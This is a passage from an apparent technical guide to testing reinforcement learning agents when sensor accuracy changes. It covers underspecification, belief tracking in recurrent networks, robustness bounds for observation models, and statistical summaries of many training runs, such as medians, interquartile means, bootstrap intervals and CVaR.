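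This is a change in the dynamics, but because the system has one actuator and one sensor, a calibration error that made the sensor readings 0.6 per cent too large would destabilise it just as commands 0.6 per cent too large do. Additional zero-mean noise would not, because in a linear system it makes the machine shake more without changing whether its errors die out. An agent could therefore pass at every Gaussian noise level tested and still fail because of a tiny scale error.

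In an example reported by Venkataraman and Seiler, training with more noise did not protect the controller against a different kind of error. Raising the process noise, the random pushes on the machine itself, made the controller's stability margins smaller. Multiplying its commands by a random factor during training, for example between 0.8 and 1.2, made them larger. Larger perturbations of this kind increased the margins further but also led to worse performance.

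### When a cleaner sensor does harm

The slope K/(2 − K) is positive for every gain between 0 and 1, so a fixed filter never does worse on a cleaner sensor than it did on the noisy one, though it can do worse than the specialist there. Some learned agents do get worse on a cleaner sensor, such as a drone discussed in the section on agents trained with noisy sensors. Giving the sensor too little weight is not enough to explain that. Two other explanations seem plausible, but both are hypotheses until someone tests them on the agent in question.

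The first explanation is that clean readings give the network inputs unlike any it was trained on. This is a weak explanation for a network that takes in a single reading, because noise widens the range of readings and the true values lie well inside it. It is more plausible for a network with memory, which also receives the differences between readings. If a drone hovers and its sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, two successive readings lie within a centimetre of each other only about 0.6 per cent of the time, whereas with a perfect sensor they always do. The network may never have learned what to do with such steady input.

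The second reason is that the policy relies on noise to get unstuck. For example, a corridor might have a left cell, a right cell and a goal beyond the right cell. A badly trained agent goes right when it reads "left cell" and left when it reads "right cell". If its readings are correct 80 per cent of the time, it eventually misreads the right cell and moves on to the goal. Its success rate would look perfect, even though it needs 11.25 steps on average from the left cell and always going right would take two. With a perfect sensor, it would walk back and forth between the two cells forever.

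A tester can separate the two explanations by running the agent on the clean sensor and replacing a few of its actions with random ones. If the agent recovers, it was probably stuck. If it recovers only when the tester instead adds a little noise to the readings, unfamiliar input is the more likely cause.

### Training leaves some choices open

Suppose a drone flies down a corridor 4 metres wide with a distance sensor on each side. It can work out its distance from the left wall from the left reading d₁, from the right reading as 4 − d₂, or from any mixture of the two:

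x̂ = w·d₁ + (1 − w)(4 − d₂)

Suppose a flying agent has two position sensors and estimates its position by giving weight w to the first reading and 1 − w to the second. With perfect sensors, every w gives the exact position, so policies with different values of w fly the same way and earn the same return. If the sensors then have independent errors, each with variance σ², the variance of the estimate is (w² + (1 − w)²)σ². That is 0.5σ² for w = 0.5, σ² for w = 1, and 13σ² for w = 3. Training with perfect sensors does not favour w = 0.5 over w = 3, so which one a policy learns depends on its initial parameters and other accidents of the run.

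D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) makes this precise for prediction problems with the ε-optimal set, which contains all functions that do almost as well as possible on a given data distribution. For an agent, the analogous set contains every policy π with

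J(π; training sensor) ≥ best J − ε

where J is the expected return. The agent's score at another accuracy is underspecified to the extent that the policies in this set differ there. In the corridor, ε can be zero and the set still contains policies whose position errors differ by a factor of 26 in variance.

Underspecification differs from built-in trust in that successful runs can have quite different shortfalls. With built-in trust, the training noise determines the Kalman filter's gain, so every successful run should have roughly the same gain and shortfall. Training with a little noise on both sensors would remove the ambiguity in the corridor, since w = 0.5 would then score best, but it would not determine what the agent does if only the left sensor fails.

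Venkataraman and Seiler provide a clear example from learned control, although it again concerns the response of the machine. They ran their random search 100 times on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. The resulting controllers had similar costs, between 0.0076 and 0.0087. Their disk margins, which measure how much the strength and timing of the response can change before the system becomes unstable, ranged from 1.012 to 1.396, where 1 means no tolerance. Some controllers were therefore close to instability while others could tolerate larger changes, and this would be hard to tell from their costs alone.

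The evidence on observation noise comes from Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with perfect sensors to control two chaotic systems, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. For each system they trained 50 agents, ten at each of five settings of an entropy bonus, which rewards random actions. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all agents had the same objective for the rest.

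They then added Gaussian noise at three levels and measured how much each agent's cost rose, as a fraction of its cost without noise. The rise varied with the size of a bonus that the agents had received only early in training. In the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, agents with a larger bonus had a smaller rise in cost. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, a model of unstable waves and flames, a larger bonus helped only up to a point, and the largest bonus made the agents less robust again.

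The measure divides by each agent's noise-free cost, so differences in that cost could explain part of the effect, as they could for the fraction retained. The results show that early training affects robustness to noise, but the agents may not have been equally good without noise.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues also suggest that robust agents differ inside their networks. A layer's norm measures how much the layer can stretch its input, and the product of all the layers' norms gives an upper limit on how far the action can move when a reading changes by one unit. This product tended to be smaller in the more robust agents. The lower the limit, the less a given sensor error can change the action. With perfect sensors, a smooth policy and a jumpy one can choose the same actions in every state the agent visits, yet respond differently to the slightly altered readings that noise would produce.

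### What a recurrent network learns to remember

An agent with a recurrent network has no explicit belief and no formula for Z. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether the network learns something equivalent in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They trained recurrent networks to predict the return of each action, and during training they measured the mutual information between the network's running summary and the exact or simulated belief.

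One task was a T-shaped maze. The agent sees at the start which way the treasure lies, walks down a long corridor, and has to turn toward the treasure at the end. With a corridor of 50 cells, a perfect summary would carry 6.67 bits about the state, and the best networks reached about 6.5. No network with less than 5 bits obtained the maximum return. In another task, the agent had to climb a mountain using only noisy altitude readings (standard deviation 0.1), and again the information and the return rose together. When Lambrechts and colleagues added irrelevant quantities to the state, the networks carried less information about them as training went on, and came to track the part of the belief that mattered for reward.

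They point out that this holds for the histories that the learned policy itself produces. To test how far it generalises, they made the agents' actions increasingly random. The summary carried less information as the actions became more random, but the information still increased over the course of training, even for completely random behaviour. They did not change the sensor, so their results do not show whether a network still tracks the belief when its readings become more or less accurate. The tracking could fail in two ways.

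The network could treat the new sensor's readings as if they were as accurate as the old sensor's. If the new sensor is worse, the network would be overconfident, like the hovering drone that kept computing with an outdated accuracy. Its answer would still be right for the sensor it learned with, so the network would not have malfunctioned.

Alternatively, the network could receive sequences of readings that were rare or absent in training, and its summary of them may not correspond to any sensible belief. For example, a tiger agent that opens a door once one side leads by two hearings will still be listening after four hearings only if the first two disagree and so do the next two. At accuracy p, this has probability (2p(1 − p))², which is 0.9 per cent of episodes at an accuracy of 0.95 and 21 per cent at 0.65. After six hearings the figures are 0.09 and 9.4 per cent. An agent trained at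 0.95 will therefore rarely have received the long contradictory sequences that a worse sensor produces more often. Exploration should help, because random actions, such as listening for longer than necessary, make the training histories more varied. Lambrechts and colleagues give this as one reason why their networks generalised as well as they did.

### Inferring the accuracy from the readings

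If the accuracy varies between training episodes, the agent can learn to estimate it. In the tiger problem, two hearings agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

The probability that two hearings agree is 0.905 at an accuracy of 0.95, 0.745 at 0.85, 0.625 at 0.75 and 0.545 at 0.65. The agent can count how often its hearings agree without knowing where the tiger is.

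Suppose the sensor's accuracy is either 0.95 or 0.65, with equal probability. If the first two hearings disagree, the probability that the accuracy is 0.95 falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If they agree, that probability rises only to 62 per cent. After two hearings that agree, an agent that considers both accuracies is 91 per cent sure of the tiger's position, so it has good reason to listen again, whereas an agent trained only at 0.95 would be 99.7 per cent sure.

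Distinguishing similar accuracies takes much longer. Accuracies of 0.85 and 0.75 produce agreement rates that differ by 12 percentage points, and with 100 separate pairs of hearings, the measured rate has a standard error of nearly 5 points. A single tiger game is far too short for this, so the agent would need a memory that lasts across games. Agreement also can't reveal a reversed sensor, because accuracies of 0.85 and 0.15 produce the same agreement rate, so the agent would have to open a door and see what happens.

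*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) tested agents in a game of this kind. Each episode has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and a hidden noise level σ between 0.3 and 1.2. At each step the agent sees the label plus Gaussian noise and either waits, for a reward of −0.05, or guesses the label, for a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. One agent had no memory, another kept a running summary of the evidence, and another kept a running mean and a measure of uncertainty.

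Within the training range, the three agents had average returns of 0.909, 0.924 and 0.919. When Xiao tested the same agents at noise levels between 1.2 and 1.8, their average returns fell to 0.630, 0.643 and 0.650. The agent that tracked its uncertainty waited longer as the noise increased, as desired. However, with three seeds per agent, its lead of 0.007 is within the spread of the results.

The worse sensor made some of the drop inevitable, but not all of it. A simple calculation shows that a fixed rule that always waits three times and then guesses from the average of its four readings would return about 0.67 over the harder range, more than any of the trained agents. Training across accuracies taught these agents to adapt within the training range, but beyond it they still guessed too early. They also became less well calibrated, with the typical gap between an agent's confidence and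 its actual success rate growing from about 0.025 to 0.16.

One variant received extra training to match the exact beliefs the simulator computed. Its return outside the range was only 0.634, and it had the worst calibration there, 0.170. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that a network can learn the right beliefs for its training sensors without learning the general rule behind them.

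### How much change can a policy take?

A cross-evaluation table starts from a sensor accuracy and gives a score. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, turn the question round: for a given policy and an acceptable loss, how much can the observation model change? They allow every probability in the original model Z₀ to move by up to δ:

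|Z′(o|a,s′) − Z₀(o|a,s′)| ≤ δ

The probabilities of the readings for each state and action must still add up to 1, and readings that were impossible must remain impossible. The answer is the largest δ for which the policy's value stays above the threshold even under the worst permitted model.

The sensor can change in two ways. Under a *fixed* deviation, which Kraske and colleagues call "sticky", the new probabilities depend only on the state and the action, as when a sensor goes out of calibration and stays that way. Under a *history-dependent* deviation, they can also depend on what the agent has done and observed so far, so the sensor may err at whichever moments hurt the policy most. History-dependent deviations include every fixed one, so the tolerable δ is never larger for them than for fixed deviations.

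A small rover problem shows the difference between fixed and history-dependent deviations. The rover measures the size and texture of the sand ahead to decide whether it can cross. Large sand is safe if it is smooth, and small sand is safe if it is angular. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. The harmful texture reading is "smooth" if the rover has read the size correctly, but "angular" if it has misread the size as small. A fixed deviation has the same error rate in both situations, while a history-dependent one can produce the worse reading each time. With a permitted loss of 10 per cent, the policy tolerates δ = 0.1078 in the fixed case and 0.1006 in the history-dependent case.

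A larger δ only adds models to the permitted set, so the worst value can't rise as δ grows. This *monotonicity* lets the method use bisection to find the largest δ at which the policy passes. It first checks δ = 1, and if the policy passes, the search is over. Otherwise it checks 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on. Each of these later checks halves the interval that contains the answer, so 24 are enough for a precision of one ten-millionth.

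Each check must find the worst model for one value of δ. This requires the policy to be a *finite-state controller*, which has a limited number of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, and each reading moves the controller to another node. The tiger rule with a lead of two needs only five nodes, three for listening (at leads of −1, 0 and 1) and one for opening each door. Combining the nodes with the states of the world gives a Markov chain, and a computer can calculate its value by repeated updating.

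For history-dependent deviations, Kraske and colleagues prove that the error rates need to depend only on the current node, because the node contains all of the policy's memory. The computing time then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their program handled a chain of 1.5 million states in about half an hour. Fixed deviations are harder because the same unknown probability appears in many places, and the version of the program for them ran out of memory on a six-step tiger problem.

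The following table gives the largest δ for three standard problems under history-dependent deviations. In RockSample, a robot moves around a grid and uses a noisy sensor to check which rocks are worth collecting. In the baby problem, a carer decides when to feed a baby who sometimes cries without being hungry.

| Permitted loss of value | Tiger | RockSample(5,5) | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 | 0.0268 |
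| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 | 0.1405 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 1 | 0.2622 |
| 65% | 0.0367 | 1 | 0.3848 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 | 0.4980 |

In the tiger problem, a δ of 0.0469 removes 85 per cent of the policy's value. A hand calculation confirms this. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting for a lead of two is worth 19.4 points at an accuracy of 0.85 and 2.9 at 0.803. The probability of opening the tiger's door in a game rises only from 3.0 to 5.7 per cent, but each mistake loses 100 points, and the original value was a small surplus of gains over losses. In RockSample, even δ = 1, which lets the sensor be as misleading as the rules allow, reduces the value by no more than 35 per cent, because the rest of the robot's reward doesn't depend on the noisy readings.

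The contrast depends partly on units, as with the fraction retained, and partly on how much each task relies on its sensor. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, found similar differences among agents trained and scored under the same noise. Noise with a variance of 1 in the pole's angle or velocity badly impaired agents balancing a pole on a cart, while noise hardly affected agents swinging up a two-link arm.

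The method can also compare policies that look equally good. In one case study, two policies inspect parts, half of which are defective. One was written for a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time and the other for a machine that is right about 90 per cent. Each lets through roughly 1 in 100 defective parts on its own machine. Kraske and colleagues found that the policy for the less accurate machine tolerated far more measurement error at most thresholds, an advantage that its in-distribution score did not show.

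A δ found in this way is a guarantee about every permitted sensor, up to the precision of the calculation, whereas a table covers only the accuracies in its columns. The calculation needs the exact transition probabilities, rewards and original observation model, so the guarantee holds only if these are correct, and a simulator that only produces samples is not enough. The method also does not apply directly to a recurrent neural network, because the network's running summary can take a practically unlimited number of values. A tester would first have to approximate the network with a finite-state controller, and the guarantee would then apply to the approximation.

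The test is also uninformative for agents trained with clean sensors. If the original model is a perfect sensor, every wrong reading has probability zero and must stay impossible. The permitted set then contains only the perfect sensor, whatever the value of δ, so the policy passes at δ = 1 without facing a single error. A meaningful test has to start from a model in which errors are possible and specify what the controller does after each one.

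## Summarising many runs with medians and interquartile ranges

The scores in the tiger table come from formulas, so each cell holds one exact number. With neural networks, each run produces a different agent, often with a different score in the same cell. The agents start from different weights, and they also choose different actions and so learn from different data, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out.

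In one of its examples, 1,000 agents learned to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, all with the same algorithm and hyperparameters. Most ended with a return of about −450, but some reached −250. The mean was about −425, which is not typical of either group. A tester who trained only one agent would probably report about −450 and not find out that the same code can reach −250.

### Episodes, runs and configurations

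Scores in a cross-evaluation table vary with the test episodes, the seed and the configuration. Testing an agent for more episodes reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the episodes.

Suppose that a training method produces drones with an average success rate of 0.6, and that the success rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs. If a tester trains R agents and flies each for E episodes, the variance of the average score is

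σ²(run)/R + σ²(episode)/(R·E)

In this example, σ²(run) is 0.04 and σ²(episode) is 0.2 on average. With one agent and 1,000 episodes, the tester knows that agent's success rate to within about 3 percentage points, but the result has a standard error of 20 points as an estimate of the training method's success rate. Testing ten agents for 100 episodes each takes the same number of test flights and reduces the standard error to 6.5 points.

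Scores can depend even more on hyperparameter configurations than on seeds. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained agents on fixed datasets with ten algorithms. In 92 per cent of the algorithm and dataset combinations they compared, scores varied more across configurations than across seeds. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two spreads were about equal. A tester who pools runs from many configurations therefore mostly measures sensitivity to hyperparameters. To measure the effect of the seed, the tester has to hold the configuration fixed. The next section covers the problems with choosing that configuration.

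### What each summary leaves out

Suppose eight agents with the same configuration have these success rates in one cell, from worst to best:

0.10, 0.52, 0.60, 0.76, 0.80, 0.88, 0.92, 0.94

The *mean* is the sum of the eight scores divided by eight, 0.69. It estimates the expected score of the next agent, but one very bad or very good run can change it a lot. If the worst agent had scored 0.50 instead of 0.10, the mean would be 0.74.

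The *median* is the middle score or, with an even number of runs, the average of the two middle scores. Here it is 0.78. Half the agents do at least this well, but the median doesn't show how badly the others do.

The *quartiles* are the 25th and 75th percentiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Here they are 0.56 and 0.90, each halfway between two neighbouring scores, although some programs interpolate differently. The *interquartile range* (IQR) is the distance between them, 0.34. It measures the spread of only the middle half of the scores, and it can be the same whether the scores are spread evenly or form two clusters.

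The *interquartile mean* (IQM) is the mean of the middle half of the scores. With n runs, one drops the k lowest and k highest scores, where k is n/4 rounded down, and averages the rest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this rule to nine runs, dropping two scores at each end and averaging the other five. For the eight drones, the IQM is (0.60 + 0.76 + 0.80 + 0.88) ÷ 4 = 0.76. Like the median and the IQR, it would not change if the worst agent had scored 0.50.

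### Twenty runs, four successes

Medians and interquartile ranges work reasonably well when most scores lie near the middle. But many reinforcement learning tasks produce no middling scores, because an agent either discovers how to reach the goal or never does. Suppose each run has a 0.2 probability of producing an agent that always succeeds, and otherwise produces one that always fails. A tester trains 20 agents, and 4 succeed.

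Sorted from worst to best, the scores are sixteen zeros and four ones. The median and both quartiles are 0, so the IQR is also 0. The IQM is the mean of the sixth to fifteenth scores, which is 0 because they are all zeros. The mean of all the scores is 0.2 and the maximum is 1.

A reader who saw only the median and the IQR would conclude that the method reliably fails. In fact, anyone who can afford several runs has a good chance of getting a perfect agent. The probability that at least one of n runs succeeds is

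1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 67 per cent for 5 runs and 99 per cent for 20. The maximum therefore depends heavily on how many agents the tester trained.

The mean of 0.2 is misleading in a different way, because 20 agents that each succeed in a fifth of their episodes would have the same mean. None of those agents would be worth using, whereas here the user can keep the four good agents and discard the rest. The IQR is also unstable. If six runs had succeeded instead of four, the upper quartile, and therefore the IQR, would be 1 instead of 0.

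A single number can't summarise scores like these, so the tester should show every run, for example as a column of dots. If the scores are all close to 0 or 1, a count such as "4 of 20" gives the same information. The count should come with an interval for the probability that a new run succeeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that still works when every run succeeds or every run fails. The interval is 92.9 to 100 per cent for 50 successes in 50 runs, and 8 to 42 per cent for 4 in 20.

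### The spread depends on the test sensor

Agents that perform almost identically in-distribution can differ widely when the sensor changes. In *CDRL*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play a version of Pong from noise-free images, then tested them with Gaussian noise added to the images. They compared an ordinary baseline network with their own design, CDRL, which imitates the wiring of the cerebellum. The table shows win rates over five seeds when the game also replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one 5 per cent of the time. The ± values are most likely standard deviations across the five agents.

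| Observation noise | Baseline | CDRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.83 ± 0.16 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.54 ± 0.29 | 0.81 ± 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.48 ± 0.30 | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.31 ± 0.06 | 0.38 ± 0.18 |

The baseline's spread starts small, grows to seven times its original size as noise increases, and then almost disappears. All five agents play well with clean images and badly at a noise level of 5. At a noise level of 2, some probably play badly while others still win most of their games. For example, win rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have about the same mean and spread as the table shows for that level. We would expect this pattern from underspecification, since training on clean images did not require the agents to behave alike on noisy ones.

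The number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues would have needed about 50 times as many agents to measure the baseline's mean as precisely at a noise level of 2 as at 0. At a noise level of 2, CDRL leads by 0.27, but if the ± values are standard deviations, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the lead goes from about −0.13 to 0.67. CDRL also leads at the other five noise levels in the table, but this is weaker support than independent comparisons would give, because the same ten agents produced all six results.

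A tester who plans the number of runs from the in-distribution spread will therefore often train too few agents. It is better to test a few agents in every column first, then base the number of runs on the column with the largest spread.

### How many runs are enough?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, calculates how many runs a tester needs to detect a true difference Δ between two methods. For a standard deviation σ across runs, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the usual formula is

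n ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)² runs per method

With a σ of 5 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a difference of 3 points takes 44, and a difference of 2 points takes 99. The guide also warns against basing this calculation on the variation between test questions, which corresponds to the spread between episodes.

The formula requires a good estimate of σ, and a few runs may not provide one. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robots that must obey safety limits, includes a test with 20 seeds per method. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a method's mean was, on average, about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, which nobody could have detected from those three runs alone.

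Rare failures cause the same problem. In another example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5 per cent of runs produce very poor agents. A set of ten runs then includes no failure 60 per cent of the time, so the tester usually overestimates the mean and sees almost no spread. Here, about 20 runs were enough to show the true variation, and 30 to estimate the mean accurately. In general, according to the paper, 5 runs are almost never enough to support strong claims, and even 30 can be too few if the scores are very uneven.

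### Intervals from resampling

*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) points out that the standard deviation measures how much runs differ, while a confidence interval for the mean measures how uncertain the mean is. With more runs, the width of the interval shrinks towards zero, but the standard deviation settles at its true value. A narrow interval is therefore no evidence that the next agent will score close to the mean.

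The *bootstrap* is the most common way to compute an interval without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. From n scores, a program draws n at random with replacement, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. It computes the summary of this new sample, then repeats this, say, 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of a 95 per cent interval.

For the 20 runs with four successes, the bootstrap gives the following intervals:

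| Summary | Value | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.40 |
| Median | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| IQR | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| IQM | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |

The interval for the median has no width because a resample needs at least ten successes for its median to change, which happens in only about 0.3 per cent of resamples. The median is 0, so the interval isn't wrong, but it could lead readers to think that all runs behave alike. The interval for the IQR covers every possible value, so 20 runs are not enough to measure the IQR of scores like these.

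Resampling also can't produce an outcome that never occurred. If all 20 runs succeed, every resample contains only successes and the interval for the mean has no width either, although the true failure rate could still be several per cent. The Wilson interval is most useful in this case.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested such intervals using 200 runs of an algorithm on each of 26 Atari games. They drew small sets of these runs and counted how often the interval contained the value for all 200. For the mean on a single game, the intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to the intended 95 per cent, and for many games 30 were too few. For summaries over all 26 games, 5 to 10 runs per game were enough. Agarwal and colleagues used a *stratified* bootstrap, which resamples each game's runs separately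 so that every game keeps its weight.

Many papers now follow this method with a handful of runs, but a cell of a cross-evaluation table usually contains scores from only one task, so it needs more runs.

### Performance profiles and the worst runs

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the whole distribution as a *performance profile*. For each possible score τ, the profile shows the fraction of runs that score higher:

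F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) ÷ (number of runs)

With several tasks, researchers put the scores on a common scale, calculate this fraction for each task, and average the fractions. The curve starts at or near 1 and falls as τ increases. The median is the score at which the curve crosses 0.5, and if no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve. For the 20 runs, the curve is flat at 0.2 from 0 to 1, which makes it easy to see that no run scored between those values.

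A profile for each test condition would show whether a worse sensor makes all agents slightly worse or a few much worse. It would also show the share of runs that meet a user's minimum requirement. If a drone must succeed in 90 per cent of flights, that share is the height of the profile's curve at 0.9. When the curves of two training methods cross, the better method depends on the requirement.

Some users care mostly about the worst outcomes. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) pairs the IQR, which measures dispersion, with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which measures risk. CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of the scores. For the eight drones above and α = 0.25, it is the average of 0.10 and 0.52, or 0.31, so unlike the IQR it takes the worst agent into account. Both measures can be used across runs or across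 repeated tests of one finished agent. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the IQR for differences between training runs and CVaR for the worst episodes of trained agents.

Chan and colleagues applied their measures to five algorithms that control simulated bodies, with 30 runs per task. SAC and a related algorithm, TD3, had the best median performance during training, but after training both did relatively poorly on dispersion and risk across repeated tests of the same agent.

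One step in their method is unsuitable for a cross-evaluation table. To compare algorithms with different score ranges, they divide the dispersion and risk of trained agents by the median performance. The median usually falls under a noisier sensor, so the ratio can rise even if the agents' scores are no more spread out. The ratio is meaningless when the median is near zero or negative, as in the tiger game. The undivided IQR is safer for comparisons within a column.

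### Variation from one episode to the next

After choosing an agent, the user cares about how consistently it performs and no longer about differences between runs. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) illustrates this with two breakfast-cooking robots that have the same expected return. One makes a superb breakfast 85 per cent of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. Most people would probably prefer the other robot, which makes a slightly less good breakfast every day.

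To take this into account, they subtract a penalty from the expected return P:

LCB = P − α·σ

LCB stands for *lower confidence bound*, σ is the spread of the agent's returns over repeated episodes, and the user chooses α according to how much consistency matters. The main measure of σ is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the returns from their median, with the IQR mentioned as an alternative.

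The MAD and the IQR can both miss the problem in the example. Suppose a superb breakfast scores 1, a burnt one scores 0, and the consistent robot's breakfasts always score 0.85. More than half of the first robot's breakfasts score 1, so its median is 1 and its MAD is 0. Its quartiles are also both 1, so its IQR is 0. The LCB is then 0.85 for both robots, whatever the value of α. The standard deviation does differ between the first robot and the consistent one (0.36 and 0), as does the CVaR for the worst 15 per cent of breakfasts (0 and 0.85). Real returns vary more smoothly, but a measure that ignores the tails will still largely miss a failure that happens in 15 per cent of episodes.

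Flageat and colleagues trained ten agents per algorithm and tested each for 256 episodes, with the same kind of noise as in training. With observation noise on a simulated four-legged robot, the typical MAD was 56 for SAC, 144 for TD3 and 0.7 for evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network's weights and move towards those that raise the return. There seems to be a trade-off, because agents trained with evolution strategies also had lower expected returns. A low MAD alone doesn't show that an agent performs well, since an agent that always fails can also have one.

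### Comparing the same agents across columns

In a cross-evaluation table, each agent appears in every column of its row. The scores in two columns are therefore not independent, and the tester can use this. For example, five agents might have these success rates under two sensors:

| Agent | Accurate sensor | Noisy sensor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
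| 3 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The means are 0.70 and 0.616. If the tester treats the columns as separate groups of agents, the difference of 0.084 has a standard error of 0.10 and could easily be due to chance. But every agent lost between 7 and 10 points. The standard error of the five *paired differences* is only 0.005, so the noisy sensor clearly does harm. The variance of a difference between two scores A and B is

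σ²(A) + σ²(B) − 2ρ·σ(A)·σ(B)

where ρ is their correlation across runs. The closer ρ is to 1, the more the differences between agents cancel out.

Pairing is less certain to help when the tester compares two training conditions, because each condition produces its own agents. The tester can use the same seeds in both conditions, but this narrows the interval only if seeds that give good results in one tend to do so in the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found such a correlation in a simulated economy where a government learned tax policies with and without a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, most correlations were above 0.9. In one comparison, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95 per cent interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

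With Atari games, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues ran one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. If a seed doesn't predict the score of the same algorithm, it is unlikely to help much in comparing two different ones. Sharma adds that a negative correlation would make pairing worse than using independent seeds. The tester should therefore check the correlation before relying on shared seeds. When one agent is tested under several sensors, its scores are paired automatically.

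The bootstrap should also resample whole agents, so that each draw picks an agent and takes its full row of scores, including all its episodes. Five agents with 100 episodes in each of six columns produce 3,000 episodes but only five independent runs. If each agent were equally good or bad in all six columns, treating the 30 cell scores as independent would make the interval for the average about 2.4 times too narrow. Comparing two training conditions means resampling the agents in each condition separately and recalculating the difference in every column.

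The difference between two medians can differ from the median change per agent. If three agents score 0, 5 and 10 on one sensor and 5, 10 and 0 on another, both medians are 5, so the difference between them is 0. The agents' scores change by +5, +5 and -10, so the median change is +5. The difference between the medians compares typical scores on the two sensors, while the median change measures how much a typical agent's score changes. A paper should state which it reports.

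A large table also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 95 per cent level and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64 per cent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends widening the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons, or controlling the expected share of false discoveries. Another solution is to decide before testing which few comparisons matter.

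### Median, IQM or mean?

Agarwal and colleagues argue against the median mostly because it wastes data. To test this, they compared an Atari algorithm with a copy of itself with artificially raised scores. Medians needed 25 runs per game to establish a 25 per cent improvement and about 100 to establish a 10 per cent one, while interquartile means (IQMs) needed fewer. One can also calculate that, for normally distributed scores, the median needs about 57 per cent more runs than the mean to be equally precise, and the IQM about 20 per cent more. Agarwal and colleagues also object that an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median.

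However, their median is taken across games, and most of the argument for the IQM also concerns collections of tasks. Some Atari games are trivially easy and others almost impossible, so trimming both ends keeps them from dominating the result. In a single cell of a cross-evaluation table, all the runs face the same task, so the lowest quarter consists of the agents that failed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* argues that dropping them hides a fault of the algorithm. Its examples include agents that learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode.

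Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use the interquartile mean (IQM) with bootstrap intervals when they combine many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests trained agents on modified Atari games, uses it instead of the mean because a few extreme scores can inflate the mean. Omi and colleagues combine it with the average shortfall from expert performance, which, unlike the IQM, counts failures.

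The IQM can hide runs that collapse, as two recent papers show. In *SUN* (2026), one version of a new method ranks second by IQM but fifth by the median of the task means, because some of its runs collapse on the two hardest mazes. Those runs lower the task means, and therefore the median, but the IQM trims them. *SUN* still defends the IQM as a measure of typical performance. *R2R2* (2026) also reports the mean, because its method's main benefit is preventing collapses. The method's lead over the baselines is larger by mean than by IQM.

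In tests of robustness to sensor noise, collapses are among the most important results, so the IQM should not be the only summary. In a single cell, the median and quartiles describe typical agents, and the mean is worth adding because it falls when a few agents fail. If the mean is far from the median, or the dots for individual runs form two groups, the number of failed runs is more informative than the mean or the median. Across many tasks, the IQM is a sensible main summary as long as the mean or the CVaR appears next to it.

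## Maxima and the choice of hyperparameters

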